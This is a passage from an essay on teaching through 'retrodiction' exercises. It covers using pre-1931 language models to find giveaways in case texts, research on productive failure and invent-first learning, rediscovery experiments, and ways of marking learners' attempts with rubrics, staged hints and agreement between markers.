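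Less famous cases would be safer, because fewer people already know the answers. Fewer people know how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game among three players than between two, and Lord's paradox is less familiar than Simpson's. But the three-player problem is a variation on a famous one, and Lord's paradox still lacks an agreed answer, as other obscure confusions may. Confusions that a field has clearly resolved, with a resolution that matters, tend to get into textbooks.

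Obscure cases also take more work to prepare, because there are fewer histories to draw on and fewer experts to check the answer key. Learners may find them dull. In the comments on *Quantified Intuitions*, which announced a website with Pastcasting and other exercises, one user complained that some questions about which film had won a prize were not very interesting to forecast. An organiser who finds a good obscure case can't reuse it with the same people, and has to hope nobody posts the resolution online alongside the case's name.

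### Models trained only on old text

Some developers have tried to keep the later knowledge out of language models by training them from scratch on text published before a certain year. The largest model described here is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Introducing talkie* gives its training data as 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1931. It also mentions several similar projects, including Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, whose model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026) describes a smaller project that used 28,035 British books from 1837 to 1899.

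One purpose of these models resembles a retrodiction exercise with a machine as the learner. In a post on talkie, Willison repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hla trained GPT-1900 on physics problems like this. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model is given experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain them.

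An organiser might use such a model to find giveaways in a case text by measuring the surprise of each word under the model. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the word's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of one in a million has a surprise of about 20. Talkie's developers calculated the surprise of short descriptions of historical events. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their report that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

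An organiser could run a draft through the model and recheck any sentence with unusually high surprise. This should catch "algorithm" in its modern sense, and might catch an old word in a new role. It would also produce false alarms. For example, a text about Hilbert's problem that stops in 1932 has to mention Gödel's theorem of 1931, which is too late for talkie. Since the rise in surprise is clearest for the 1950s and 1960s, the test may be weak for ideas from the mid-1930s, such as Turing's. The test also can't detect a suspicious selection of facts, because a paragraph about people who calculate by hand would be ordinary text for a model of 1930.

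An organiser could catch some of these giveaways by writing down the resolution in a few plain sentences and measuring the probability the model assigns to them given the case text. The organiser then deletes one suspect paragraph, such as the one on human computers, and measures again. If the probability drops sharply, the paragraph was giving the resolution away. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this with a case text, so nobody knows how well it would work.

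The models' small size is a serious limit. If talkie can't solve a case, the organiser learns almost nothing, because the model may be too weak to follow the argument. A small model might also miss a hint that any mathematics graduate would notice. GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 English words, so a long case text wouldn't fit. A success would be more informative. If a weak model with no knowledge of the resolution can produce it from the case text, the text probably reveals too much.

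This reasoning only works if the model has no later knowledge, and collections of old text sometimes include later material. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the underlying model "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla trained another version without it. The training text for both talkie and GPT-1900 is too recent for the cases that people resolved before 1900, such as infinity and the division of stakes.

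Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into one that answers questions, can bring later knowledge back in. If developers use a modern model to write the practice conversations or grade the answers, some of its knowledge may pass into the model being trained. *Introducing talkie* counts training on another model's output as indirect training on the web. Hla's physics training also gives hints through its choice of topics, which include the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. These are among the findings that overturned the old physics, and someone in 1900 wouldn't have known to choose them from all the puzzles of the day. An organiser who only wants to measure surprise can avoid both problems by using the raw model, since the calculation doesn't require it to hold a conversation.

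## Whether trying first teaches more than being told

Hiding the answer from learners takes a lot of work, and is only worth it if the attempt teaches them something they wouldn't learn by reading the answer straight away. Most attempts will fail. More than two centuries passed between Galileo's puzzle about the square numbers and Cantor's definition, so a learner with one free afternoon will probably not find that definition. The exercise therefore only works if people learn from failed attempts.

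Education researchers have tested a version of this claim in schools since the 1990s. They give some students a problem before the lesson that explains how to solve it, and give others the lesson first. The students are mostly teenagers studying topics such as density and standard deviation, but those who get the problem first follow the same order as in a retrodiction exercise.

### Productive failure

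*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a way of teaching in which students first work on a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned, and are then taught it. "Failure" means that the students make progress but usually don't find the standard solution by themselves.

In the main example, three football managers want to hire the most consistent of three strikers, and students have to invent a formula for consistency. The students see how many goals each striker scored in each of twenty seasons. All three strikers average 14 goals, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so neither the average nor the range shows who is most consistent.

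The usual answer is the standard deviation. We subtract the average from each season's goals, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. A student who doesn't know this might instead measure how much each striker's total changes from one season to the next.

| Striker | Average change between seasons | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Arwen | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Dave Backhand | 2.8 | 2.4 |
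| Ivan Right | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Both methods pick Backhand. But the student's formula makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right, while the standard deviation puts him close to Backhand. Arwen alternates between better and worse seasons, so his total changes a lot from year to year, although only four of his seasons are more than three goals away from 14, compared with twelve of Right's.

Reordering the seasons would change the student's result but not the standard deviation. A student who has tried the problem has a reason to ask whether the order should matter, so the teacher's explanation answers a question the student already has. Someone who only learned the formula might never notice that there was anything to decide.

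Kapur and Roll explain the benefit in much the same way. The attempt makes students use what they already know, such as averages and graphs, find out what it can't do, and begin to notice which features a good solution needs. The instruction then puts these features together. Similarly, a learner who has compared the squares with the whole numbers by two standards and got two answers is ready to see what Cantor gained by choosing one standard.

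Kapur tested the football problem in 2012 with 133 students aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore. The same teacher taught each class one of two versions of a four-lesson course. In one version, students spent 40 minutes on the problem before the teacher compared their solutions and explained the standard one. Groups produced about six solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked consistently. In the other version, the teacher first explained the concept with worked examples, and the students later used it to solve the football problem.

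All the students took a test the next day. Those who had tried first did better on questions about why the formula has the form it does, and on problems about a related idea that nobody had taught them. They were no worse at calculating. Students who had produced more solutions also learned more, although this may be because stronger students have more ideas. Because Kapur compared whole classes, differences between the classes could also have affected the results.

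### When the explanation comes first

At about the same time as Kapur, Daniel Schwartz and his colleagues were studying what an early explanation might prevent students from learning. In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) argued that a lecture works well for novices once the right experience has prepared them for it. They asked some students to invent graphs of simplified data from classic psychology experiments, and others to summarise a chapter that explained the experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture, and the students who had made the graphs learned more from it.

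Schwartz and Taylor Martin followed this in 2004 with a study of ninth-grade students, some of whom invented a measure of spread while others had ordinary teaching and practice. For some students in each group, the final test included a worked example that could help them solve a later, unfamiliar problem. Among students who got the example, those who had invented a measure did better on that problem. Without the example, the two groups did about equally well.

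On this evidence, attempting a problem makes people better at learning from an explanation of it afterwards. An organiser who tests learners before giving them the explanation could therefore miss the benefit entirely.

John Sweller, a psychologist who favours explaining first, objected that the groups in these studies differed in several ways. The inventing students had specially designed materials as well as a later explanation, so either could have caused the difference. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues accepted the criticism and ran two experiments in which everyone used the same materials (*Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, 2011).

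In the first, 128 eighth-grade students received a worksheet about companies that transport clowns in buses. Each company had two buses of different sizes but packed its clowns equally tightly in both. The researchers randomly assigned students within each class to two groups. One group read about density, saw the formula and a worked example, then calculated the density for each company. The other group had to invent a "crowdedness index". Each company could have only one value, the same method had to work for all companies, and a larger number had to mean more crowding.

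The next day, the students redrew the worksheet from memory. The researchers checked whether each company's two buses still had the same ratio of clowns to space, and looked for irrelevant details such as the clowns' features. Three more lessons on density and speed followed the same pattern. The students then had to describe the pressure in some aerosol cans and, three weeks later, the stiffness of some trampolines. Both are ratios that the lessons had not covered.

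| What the researchers measured | Invented first | Heard the explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios preserved in the redrawn worksheet | 76% | 52% |
| Irrelevant details remembered | 27% | 31% |
| Ratios used for the aerosol cans | 35% | 14% |
| Ratios used for the trampolines | 54% | 23% |
| Correct answers to ordinary word problems | 70% | 75% |

The differences in irrelevant details and word problems were small enough to be due to chance. The students who heard the explanation first had learned the formula, and 19% of them wrote it on the redrawn worksheet, though the original did not include it. But they had noticed less of what the formula describes. Before answering the question about aerosol cans, the students who heard the explanation first had attended a lecture on the importance of ratios in physics, which the inventing students had not yet heard.

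The second experiment, with 120 students at the same school, gave very similar results. This time the instructors did not know what the researchers expected. On the trampoline problem, students with below-average science grades who had tried inventing first used ratios 41% of the time, compared with 33% for students with above-average grades who had heard the explanation first.

In *Missed in Plain Sight*, a talk about this work, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues suggest that students pay attention to what a teacher tells them and that "this stops them from seeing what you're talking about". This fits the redrawn worksheets, but the two groups also had different tasks. Students inventing one index for every company had to compare the companies, while the others could calculate each density separately. Perhaps students who heard the explanation first would have noticed just as much if asked to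 compare the companies.

Eldridge (2017), in *Inventing a Solution vs. Studying a Worked Solution*, raises the related question of whether the inventing itself caused the improvement. If studying somebody else's attempt is enough preparation, an organiser could have learners spend twenty minutes finding the faults in Tartaglia's rule for dividing the stakes, instead of two hours producing their own.

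The students in these experiments also had much more help than a retrodiction exercise should give. The researchers had already decided to measure crowdedness, and they arranged the buses so that comparing them would show why size matters. The students had to invent an answer without first having to find a good question.

### The average over many studies

Kapur and Tanmay Sinha combined 166 comparisons between trying first and receiving instruction first, with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who tried first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of understanding and transfer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random student who tried first would outscore a random student who was taught first about 60% of the time. There was no clear difference on calculation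 and other procedures, where the figure was −0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15.

The average effect rose to as much as 0.58 when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. Instruction that built on the students' own solutions was among the best predictors of a larger effect. This suggests that the organiser should discuss what each learner wrote and show which part of the resolution it lacked, because handing out a page about Cantor instead would waste some of the value of the attempt. Group work also predicted larger effects overall, but when everything took place within a day, students who worked alone did better.

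Kapur was assessing his own method, and he and Sinha searched for studies among articles that cited his papers. About half of the comparisons were not strict experiments, so the groups could differ in their teachers or materials as well as in the order of the lessons. The strict experiments showed a somewhat smaller benefit, although the difference could be due to chance. Better teaching may therefore explain part of the average benefit. But the strict experiments may also have tested a weak version of the method, since they met only about a third of Kapur's design criteria on average, while the others met about three-quarters.

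Kapur and Sinha also estimated that the true effect was 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It would be unwise to rely on this figure, because correcting for this bias normally makes an effect smaller, and their method uses only statistically significant results, so it leaves out the studies that found little or no effect.

The benefit varied by learner and subject. On average, results slightly favoured instruction first for children in grades two to five, and also for general skills that apply across subjects. The second finding is a worse sign for retrodiction exercises, because they are meant to make people better at framing problems in general.

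One such skill is changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. In 2017, Catherine Chase, who had also worked on the clown experiments, and David Klahr compared the two orders for teaching it and found little difference. They suggested that students can't tell from the problem what they should be trying to do. Suppose a student has to find out whether a ball's weight affects how far it rolls. The student may try to make the ball roll as far as possible, and so change its weight, the slope and the surface all at once. The ball rolls a long way, and the student has no reason to think anything went wrong.

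Someone with a confused idea of "agent" may be in the same position. Their definition seems to work, so they don't see a failure that the known answer could explain. An organiser could address this by first teaching the general technique, such as how to look for an assumption that all the competing answers share, and then letting learners try a case. Learners would still have to discover the concept themselves.

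The studies also provide little evidence about what people learn from a specific mistake. Few of them recorded how often students failed. The review at the end of a retrodiction exercise is meant to teach which approaches don't work and why, but only one study deliberately tested whether students had learned this.

### The cognitive-load objection

In 2006 Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued that novices learn little from solving problems without guidance. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a novice who has to search for a solution has little capacity left for noticing what works and why. They may even reach the answer by trial and error and still be unable to solve the next problem. Supporters of this view want teachers to explain a concept and go through worked examples before students solve anything.

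Tuovinen and Sweller, whose work Schwartz and colleagues discuss, taught adults to program databases, either through worked examples or by letting them explore freely. Worked examples were better, especially for novices. Free exploration was effective only for people who already knew a lot.

But Kapur and Roll agree that students need direct instruction, and claim only that it works better after an attempt. A retrodiction exercise also ends with the answer, so the argument against leaving people to discover everything themselves doesn't apply to it.

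People can still hold only a limited amount in mind while they attempt a problem. Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller investigated this in 2020, using material with many interacting parts. To solve an equation, for example, we have to consider all of its terms together, whereas we can learn a list of foreign words one at a time. Their work suggests that the advantage of trying first may shrink as the number of interacting parts increases.

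If so, the cases in earlier sections should differ a good deal. In the problem of points, a learner has to consider the score, the pot and the fact that each round is even, and can test a rule on three scores in a few minutes. Turing's proof is much more demanding because the learner has to keep track of several machines, one of which ends up testing itself. It would probably be better to teach part of the proof first and leave one gap for the learner to fill.

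Some precautions against leakage add to learners' overload. Padding a case text with other facts from the period gives them more to hold in mind, and so does giving them original documents. An organiser may have to accept a little leakage in the case text, because preventing all of it would leave learners too overloaded to learn anything.

Kapur and Roll's advice on choosing problems also rules out some attractive cases. They recommend tasks that need little calculation, allow gradual progress rather than depending on a sudden insight, and let students judge their own ideas without a teacher. The problem of points fits this advice well. A learner can see without help that Pacioli's rule fails at a score of 1–0, and can improve on it without finding the right rule.

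The noisy line exercise does badly because nothing in the table of repeated copies leads learners towards Shannon's answer. An organiser could add a smaller step by asking learners to protect four bits with fewer than eight extra symbols. This makes progress possible, but it is also a strong hint.

### Rediscovering how genes are controlled

Neither Kapur nor Schwartz asked students to question how a problem was framed, but psychologists who study scientific discovery have come closer to doing so. In one well-known experiment, people could succeed only if they gave up the idea they started with, whereas Qin and Simon's participants just had to fit a formula to Kepler's data.

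*Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) based the task on a Nobel Prize-winning discovery by François Jacob and Jacques Monod. The bacterium *E. coli* produces enzymes to break down lactose only when lactose is present. Jacob and Monod found that certain genes block their production until lactose arrives.

Dunbar had 20 undergraduates at McGill University look for this mechanism by running simulated experiments on a computer. They had taken one introductory biology course, and none knew how genes are regulated. Dunbar first taught them about genes that work in the opposite way, by switching other genes on. He then showed them three new genes, called I, P and O, and asked how these controlled the enzymes. The students could remove genes, choose an amount of lactose and see how much enzyme the bacterium made.

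All 20 began by looking for a gene that switched enzyme production on. Removing such a gene should have stopped production, but production never stopped. Removing P made no difference, and removing I or O made the bacterium produce a large, fixed amount of enzyme, even without lactose.

The students responded to this in three ways:

- Six kept their idea and changed what counted as evidence for it. They decided that the controlling gene was the one whose absence gave the *least* enzyme, and chose P, which in fact did nothing.
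- Seven went on searching for a combination of missing genes that would stop production, and eventually gave up.
- Seven stopped looking for a switch and tried to explain why they were getting so much enzyme. Five of them discovered that I and O block production.

None of the other 13 found the answer. The successful students didn't take significantly more time or run more experiments than the rest, so extra effort doesn't explain their success. But the students chose their own strategies, so the successful ones may simply have been better at this sort of problem.

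Dunbar's second study dealt with this difficulty by changing the simulation so that P really did switch production on, while I and O still blocked it. The full mechanism was now more complicated, but 14 of 20 new students discovered the blocking, compared with five in the first study. They also took less time, averaging 38 minutes instead of 60. Eleven of the 14 found the switch first. Dunbar concludes that people had trouble thinking of a new idea while they were still trying to achieve their first goal. Once they had found a switch, they were free to wonder about the other results.

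An organiser writing a case text on Simpson's paradox, for example, could first ask learners which table to trust for the kidney stones, which most people want to work out anyway. The organiser could then give them the blood-pressure story and ask why it requires the other table. Learners who never get an answer to the kidney-stone question may spend the whole session looking for one.

Gorman (1994) doubted that Dunbar's task was much like real science. The instructions lead people towards the wrong idea, the experiments never go wrong, and nobody has to invent a new technique. To someone who knows little genetics, the mechanism is as arbitrary as the hidden rule in a puzzle.

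Gorman had studied one such puzzle himself, the "2-4-6 task", in which the experimenter has a secret rule about groups of three numbers and reveals only that 2, 4, 6 obeys it. People propose other groups and learn whether each one fits. In one of Gorman's versions, the rule was that the numbers must increase. When he warned people that some answers might be wrong but gave only correct ones, 79% found the rule. When 20% of the answers were actually wrong, only 13% did. Researchers on most historical problems had to cope with bad data, as Kepler did with Ptolemy's table, so a case text with the errors removed is likely to make a problem much easier than it was for them.

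How well people did on the same puzzle also depended heavily on how it was worded. When the rule was very broad (all three numbers must be different), telling people to try to disprove their own guesses didn't help, because they didn't know where to look for a group that failed. Gorman then presented the task as a search for two rules with made-up names, "DAX" and "MED". Groups of three different numbers were DAX, and groups with a repeated number were MED. People did far better, though the distinction was the same. They had a more useful way to think about the problem, but it came from the experimenter.

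Takeshi Okada and Herbert Simon later used Dunbar's genetics task to compare pairs with individuals, and the pairs were more successful. A partner can ask for an explanation when someone quietly changes what counts as evidence, as six of Dunbar's students did. Individual work had better results in short school lessons, but those studies measured what each student had learned by the end, while Okada and Simon looked at whether people made the discovery. In a pair, one person can solve the problem while the other learns little. An organiser might reasonably have learners write down their own ideas before they talk to anyone.

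This limitation applies to all of the rediscovery experiments. They show that some people can find an answer under certain conditions. But Dunbar didn't go on to teach the mechanism both to his students and to a group who had never attempted the task, so we can't tell from his results whether 60 minutes of failed experiments would have helped the students understand it.

### Learning from original texts

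Some university mathematics courses already have students work through historical sources. In the United States, the TRIUMPHS project has produced classroom units in which students read extracts from original works and answer questions between the passages. Students see how mathematicians thought before the modern concepts existed, and organisers get ready-made material.

A course of this kind can still explain the answer first. If students read Pascal's letters and then solve problems about dividing stakes, they have seen the resolution before making an attempt. To turn the course into a retrodiction exercise, the teacher would have to pause before the resolution. Students could read Tartaglia's criticism of Pacioli, try to find a better rule, and only then open the letters. Comparing this class with one that read the same pages in the ordinary order would be a fairly direct test of whether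 the attempt adds anything.

### Adults with several hours

The evidence for trying first comes mostly from mathematics and physics lessons for secondary-school and university students. Participants in an alignment course are older and know more, which is probably an advantage. Kapur and Roll report better results from secondary school onwards, and suggest that older students are better at judging their own solutions. If Tuovinen and Sweller are right about prior knowledge, a mathematics graduate should also cope better with an open-ended attempt than a beginner. But few studies have looked at postgraduates and professionals.

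*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a release from ETH Zurich, where Kapur works, describes a course in which students could attempt problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so. The course's usual pass rate was 55%, and the rate for students who attempted the problems was 20 percent higher.

These students volunteered for extra work, so they would probably have done better than average anyway. If the problems had no effect, 55% of the whole class would have passed as usual. In that case, if "20 percent higher" means that 66% of the volunteers passed, about 39% of the others must have passed. If it means 75%, then 25% of the others must have passed. Either gap is plausible between students who do optional exercises and students who don't, so the result is only weak evidence for the method.

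The length of the attempt is a bigger difference. Kapur's students spent 40 minutes on the football problem, and a single clown worksheet took less than a lesson. Some courses in the meta-analysis lasted for days, but they included teaching and tests as well as attempts, so they don't show what happens when someone struggles with one problem for six hours. The extra time might let a learner abandon a bad framing, as some of Dunbar's students did within an hour, or the learner might spend it trying variations on the same bad idea.

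A long attempt should also be compared with an equally long period of study. In Kapur's experiment, both groups had four lessons, so trying first took no extra time. Someone who spends six hours on Hilbert's problem and one hour reading Turing should know more about computability than someone who only reads for an hour. The fair comparison is with someone who studies Turing for seven hours, works through the proofs and perhaps reaches later results.

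For now, the evidence best supports an attempt of about an hour, followed by an explanation that uses what the learner wrote. The evidence gives some reason to expect the learner to understand Cantor or Pearl better than if they had spent the whole time on the explanation. Learners who are making progress could carry on longer, but an organiser has little basis for requiring everyone to do so. Kapur and Roll recommend the method for only three to five important concepts per semester, and say that a good problem usually takes two or three rounds of revision.

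## Marking an attempt against the known resolution

The best-supported version of the exercise ends with an explanation that uses what the learner wrote, so somebody has to judge the attempt first. Judging it fairly is hard if the field still disputes the answer, and it can be hard even when the answer is certain, because a learner may reach it through different reasoning or write it down from memory.

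### When a confusion counts as resolved

An organiser can look for three signs that a confusion is over: experts from different schools accept the resolution, the new concepts settle cases they weren't designed for, and the old puzzle has become routine.

The definition of computability passes all three tests. It persuaded Gödel, a former critic, whose agreement counts for more than that of Church's own students. Turing developed his definition to answer a question about logic, but mathematicians later also needed a definition of "procedure" to settle Hilbert's question about whole-number solutions. Computer science students now learn in a lecture or two why no program can solve the halting problem.

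Experts can accept an answer before anybody declares the question closed, so relying on them to tell whether it is settled isn't circular. The person who first resolves a confusion will still have to trust their own argument for a while, but an organiser choosing a case from 1654 or 1936 won't have to.

Agreement within one school of thought is much weaker evidence, because its members may have learned the same mistake from the same teachers. This matters for alignment courses, where the organiser and the learners often read the same websites.

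### Free will as a practice problem

LessWrong's wiki page *free will* offers an exercise on whether we could ever have done otherwise if the laws of physics determine everything we do. It calls the problem "fully and completely dissolved". The solution is on a separate page, *Free Will (Solution)*, where Yudkowsky and brook ask readers to make a very serious effort of their own first. Yudkowsky originally hoped to leave the problem as practice, but found he had to write out the whole solution.

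*Dissolving the Question* (2008) sets the problem, which is to describe, step by step, how a mind could produce the intuitions that keep the free will debate going. Learners get no credit for arguing that we have free will, that we don't, or that the question is meaningless, or for explaining why evolution might have favoured people who believed in free will.

Yudkowsky gives the core of his answer in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). A simple planning program starts from its current situation and keeps a list of the situations it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the list without going anywhere. To choose an action, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one, even if its code and its situation allow only one final choice. Yudkowsky argues that our brains work in a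 similar way, and that an option on the list feels like "I could do that". We then mistake this feeling for a fact about the world, and physics seems to contradict it.

Philosophers still disagree about free will. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Free will*, 59% of those who answered the free will question accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, which holds that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and 11% thought that we have no free will. Yudkowsky's answer is a kind of compatibilism, so a majority shares his general conclusion, though not necessarily his explanation. Among a narrower group of philosophers, support for compatibilism rose from 59% in 2009 to 63% in 2020. At that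 pace, it would take about 80 more years to reach 90%.

The account does somewhat better on new cases. It separates "I could have a heart attack at any time" from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to", which use "could" in different senses. It also offers a reply to people who say a machine can't make choices because it could not have done anything else. But a philosopher who rejects Yudkowsky's account of "could" will also reject this reply. The puzzle has not become routine either, since philosophers still publish on it and disagree.

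Commenters on LessWrong have also complained that the site treats the question of free will as settled when specialists consider it open. A shorter version of LessWrong's page describes free will only as "one of the relatively simpler starter problems".

Yudkowsky's test for a dissolved question is that it leaves no feeling that anything remains to be answered. He admits that people can believe they have finished when they haven't. A commenter named Robin concluded that people who have finished can't be sure of it either. Someone replied that we know when we are awake, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming. Another reader checks whether he is dreaming by holding his nose and trying to breathe, which has always worked in his dreams and never when he was awake. Markers need a check of this kind because they can't rely on how finished the learner feels.

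### How a disputed key distorts the mark

A local discussion group posted its attempt at the homework as *Solution to the free will homework problem* (2019). The group looked for a method that always gives the answer "yes" to the question "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast today?" Their method searches for a history that branches off from the real one and ends with a different breakfast. The history must fit everything the person knows, except the fact that it did not happen. Since people don't know exactly how their own minds make decisions, a different decision always fits.

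The group also listed the gaps in their attempt. They had tried the method on very few examples. They had not explained cases where we are fairly sure what we would do, such as whether we could have burned a sum of money instead of spending it. And people can imagine themselves in a situation and predict their choice, which seems to conflict with the idea that their decision process is unknown to them.

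A marker who used Yudkowsky's solution as the key would give this a good mark. The group's answer includes a search through possibilities and a mind that can't predict its own choice, and lacks only the idea that "could" describes what someone can reach by acting. But one commenter objected that nobody has established that the brain runs on an algorithm, and that assuming it does brings in determinism from the start. The same marker would have to fail a learner who handed in this objection, because it rejects the key's premise, even though many philosophers would consider it reasonable.

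Suppose 100 philosophers, with views distributed as in the survey, each write an equally good essay on free will. A marker who accepts only compatibilist answers passes about 59 and fails at least 30 of the others for their conclusions. Learners marked this way will soon work out what the teacher believes, and their marks may then rise without any improvement in how they frame problems.

One way around this is to mark whether an attempt answers the question that the organiser set. Similarly, a reader of the LessWrong post *free will is redacted* asked whether it was an attempt at the homework, because it didn't seem to address what the belief in free will is or how it works. (The author replied that he had not known about the homework when he wrote it.) People who disagree about free will could still agree on whether a post addresses that question. But in setting the homework, Yudkowsky had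 already replaced "Do we have free will?" with a question about how minds produce an intuition, which is the most important step in the framing. Learners can therefore use this problem to practise explaining an intuition, but not to practise the reframing.

An organiser can also limit the answer key to what experts agree on. With Simpson's paradox, for example, they agree on which treatment to give but dispute why the table surprises us.

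### What deserves credit

Even when the answer key is undisputed, a marker who looks only for the historical answer will reject some sound attempts and accept some that lack sound reasoning. Post's version of computability deserves as much credit as Turing's, and Fermat's way of dividing the stakes as much as Pascal's. But someone can write the correct answer, "48 coins to Ada and 16 to Ben", from memory or by using Cardano's faulty weights.

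It is better to mark the parts of a good framing separately. A simple rubric could give up to two marks for each of five things, with one mark for a partial success. Shannon's work on noisy lines shows what would earn full marks:

1. **It names the hidden assumption.** People had assumed that each bit, or each short group of bits, needs its own protection.
2. **It replaces the question with one that someone can answer.** "How well can a noisy line work?" becomes "What is the highest rate at which we can make errors as rare as we like?"
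3. **It gives a definition.** Capacity is the largest possible difference between the entropy of the input and the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output.
4. **It derives a consequence.** A line that flips 11% of its symbols can carry about half a bit per symbol.
5. **It states what would refute it.** A code that reliably sent 0.6 bits per symbol over that line would show that the theory is wrong.

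Nobody appears to have tested this proposed rubric. An organiser could start by using it to mark the historical attempts. If Pacioli's rule for dividing the stakes scores as well as Pascal's, the rubric needs more work.

### An invented attempt at dividing the stakes

The following made-up attempt illustrates the marking. The learner has to divide 64 coins when Ada leads Ben 2–1 in a match to three.

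> The old rules divide the pot according to what Ada and Ben have earned so far. I think that is the mistake, because a 2–1 lead is worth a lot in a match to three and almost nothing in a match to a hundred. I would ask what a stranger should pay to take Ada's place. A fair price is the pot multiplied by the share of the possible endings in which she wins. From 2–1 there are three endings: Ada wins the next round, Ben wins and then Ada, or Ben wins twice. Ada wins in two of them, so her place is worth 42.7 coins. It is also worth two-thirds of the pot at 9–8 in a match to ten. Anyone can test this by tossing a coin to finish the match a thousand times, and I'm wrong if Ada doesn't win about 667 times.

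| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 2 | Rejects the idea that past rounds determine the shares, and gives an example |
| Answerable question | 2 | The price of Ada's place depends only on what can still happen |
| Definition | 1 | Clear enough to use, but treats the endings as equally likely without a reason |
| Consequence | 2 | Works out a price, and applies the rule to a different match |
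| Refutation | 2 | Describes a test that could fail, and says which result would count |

The attempt scores 9 out of 10, but the answer is wrong, since Ada should get 48 coins. Running the test at the end would have exposed the mistake, because Ada would win about 750 of the thousand matches. The marker can suggest that the learner run it, and can then ask why the first ending comes up so often. This is far more useful than marking the answer wrong and referring the learner to Pascal.

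A wrong answer can get a high mark because the rubric measures framing, so the organiser should record separately whether the answer is correct. A stricter marker might argue that knowing which cases are equally likely is a central part of the resolution. Cardano went wrong at much the same step. That marker would give 0 for the definition and perhaps take a mark off the consequence because it rests on a bad definition.

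*Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) quotes a warning that rubrics, more generally, "attempt to capture the letter of a concept but risk losing the spirit". An excellent attempt might not mention what would refute it because the test is obvious, while a poor one might contain a sentence for each of the five criteria if the learner has seen the rubric. Showing the rubric beforehand also reveals that there is a hidden assumption to find. Some cases, such as squaring the circle, don't have one, and an attempt at these should be able to earn full marks by examining the usual assumption and giving a good reason to keep it.

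The rubric also can't detect prior exposure, because a learner who remembers Pascal's whole argument can score 10.

### Counting hints

Many learners will fail a hard case, and if all of them score 2 or 3, the marks reveal little about who was close. Staged hints provide a second score. The organiser writes a series of hints in advance, from vague to specific, and gives the next one when a learner has made no progress for, say, fifteen minutes. The score is the number of hints the learner needed. For the problem of points, the hints might be:

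1. Compare a 2–1 lead in a match to three with a 2–1 lead in a match to a hundred.
2. Would a stranger who bought Ada's place care how she had reached it?
3. What would Ada's place be worth if she won the next round, and if she lost it?
4. Start from 2–2, where the shares are obvious, and work backwards.

These hints address the assumption first, then the question, then the method, so the number a learner uses also shows roughly where they got stuck. Learners should write down their current answer before each hint so that the marker can apply the rubric to what they achieved alone.

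It is probably best to report both scores, for example "9 with no hints", rather than subtract a mark for each hint. That penalty would be arbitrary, since one hint may give away much more than another.

*Possibility and Could-ness* comes close to a staged reveal. Before explaining his answer, Yudkowsky asks readers to say what "could" means without using words like "possible", "choose" or "free", then gives them one last chance to work it out. The hint is clever because it rules out circular answers without pointing to the right one. At the end of the post, he poses the next part of the problem and again advises readers to think about it before continuing.

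Hints can also help an organiser compare the difficulty of cases. Suppose that 20 learners attempt each of two cases, with these invented results:

| Hints given so far | Solved case A | Solved case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 15 |

Half of the learners had solved case A by the second hint, but it took three hints for half to solve case B, so B seems harder. Nearly all the learners who solved B did so only after the third hint. That hint either gives away the answer or covers the one step that makes the case difficult. The organiser could split it into two smaller hints and see which of them helps.

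Hint scores from different cases are only comparable if the hints reveal similar amounts, which is difficult to judge. A hint written for one resolution may also be useless to a learner working towards a different one. For example, "Imagine a clerk with a pencil" is little help to someone trying to define calculable functions by equations, as Church did. A human tutor can adapt the hint to the learner's approach, but then two learners with the same score may have had different amounts of help.

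### Agreement between markers

Markers can easily disagree, as with the two possible marks for Ada's price. To find out how often this happens, an organiser can have two people mark the same attempts separately and compare the results.

Suppose that two markers each pass half of 40 attempts:

| | Second marker passes | Second marker fails |
|---|---|---|
| First marker passes | 15 | 5 |
| First marker fails | 5 | 15 |

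They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. But if both had simply tossed coins, they would have agreed on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate we would expect by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

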